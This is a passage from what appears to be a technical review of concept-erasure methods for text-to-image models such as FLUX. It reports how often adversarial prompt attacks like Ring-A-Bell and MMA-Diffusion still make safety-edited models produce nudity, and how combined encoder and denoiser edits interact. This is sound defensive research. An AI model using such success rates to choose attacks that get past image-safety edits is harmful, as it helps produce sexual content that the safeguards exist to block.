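| Ring-A-Bell, shortest | EraseAnything | 29.47% | 3.16% | 12.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell, shortest | Concept Ablation | 11.58% | 3.16% | 5.0% |
| MMA-Diffusion | ESD | 7.10% | 3.30% | 2.7% |
| MMA-Diffusion | EraseAnything | 6.60% | 2.50% | 2.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Concept Ablation | 3.20% | 4.40% | 1.2% |
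| I2P | ESD | 2.93% | 2.51% | 2.1% |
| I2P | EraseAnything | 2.64% | 1.57% | 1.9% |
| I2P | Concept Ablation | 1.83% | 1.11% | 1.3% |

The large gains are all on Ring-A-Bell. In the set of 95 short prompts, the number that produced nudity fell from 39 to 12 with ESD and from 28 to 3 with EraseAnything. CLIP scores on COCO captions hardly changed. The combinations are much less effective against MMA-Diffusion. On I2P, whose prompts come from ordinary users, adding HiRM-R to ESD removed only about one in seven of the remaining nude images.

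ESD also leaves a lot of room for improvement. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that Ring-A-Bell succeeded 45.68% of the time against ESD and only 1.38% against Receler. An extra encoder edit can't lower a rate of 1.38% by much, so the gain with ESD may be a poor guide to what HiRM would add to a stronger denoiser edit.

Other methods that intervene in two places have had mixed results too. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) added changes to the text embedding to several training-free safety methods on FLUX, which tended to lower attack success rates. It didn't always help with STG, which already modifies the embedding, because the two changes could push the embedding in different directions.

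### Two stores or two barriers?

The Ring-A-Bell results could occur even if only FLUX's denoiser held what is needed to draw nudity, because two barriers on the same path would also produce them. The results therefore don't show that FLUX stores part of the concept in each component, or that an engineer has to erase it twice.

Suppose a prompt's request for nudity has a strength of 4 and the denoiser draws nudity when the strength is above 1. An encoder edit reduces the strength by 2, and a denoiser edit raises the threshold to 3.

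| Edit | Strength | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | nudity |
| Encoder only | 2 | 1 | nudity |
| Denoiser only | 4 | 3 | nudity |
| Both | 2 | 3 | no nudity |

Neither edit blocks this prompt alone, but the two together do. In this example, the encoder stores nothing about bodies and only passes the request to the denoiser, which can still draw them after its edit. Combining edits can therefore block more than we would predict if they worked independently, even when only one component stores the concept.

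The results don't rule out two stores either. If CLIP's vector also supplied some details of the body's appearance, removing them and changing the denoiser could lower the success rate in the same way. An experimenter could test this by leaving the encoder unedited and mixing the embedding of an explicit prompt with that of a harmless one, which should gradually weaken the request. If these weaker requests failed with the edited denoiser about as often as HiRM-R's embeddings do, two barriers would be enough to explain the gain.

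In FLUX, the first barrier covers only one of the two text paths, so the request can still reach the denoising network through T5. This may be why the combination helps less on I2P than on Ring-A-Bell.

### Combined edits can damage each other's work

Lee and colleagues took a denoiser from which SPEED had erased 50 celebrities and added a text encoder from which HiRM-S had erased nudity. Accuracy on the celebrities who should have remained then fell from 88.48% to 79.30%.

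The usual measures of image quality barely reflect this, since COCO captions seldom name a famous person. Compared with HiRM-S alone, the combined model's FID rose from 6.75 to 7.43 and its CLIP score fell from 0.306 to 0.304. MMA-Diffusion's attack success rate fell from 3.30% to 1.70%, but the rate for Ring-A-Bell's longest prompts rose from zero to 2.11%, or two prompts out of 95.

A developer who wants to edit both components could install the first edit before training the second, and measure retention on the combined model throughout. The second edit's loss would then penalise damage that appears only when the two edits are combined. *EraseFlow* paired its own edited U-Net with AdvUnlearn's encoder, then trained the encoder further for much the same purpose.
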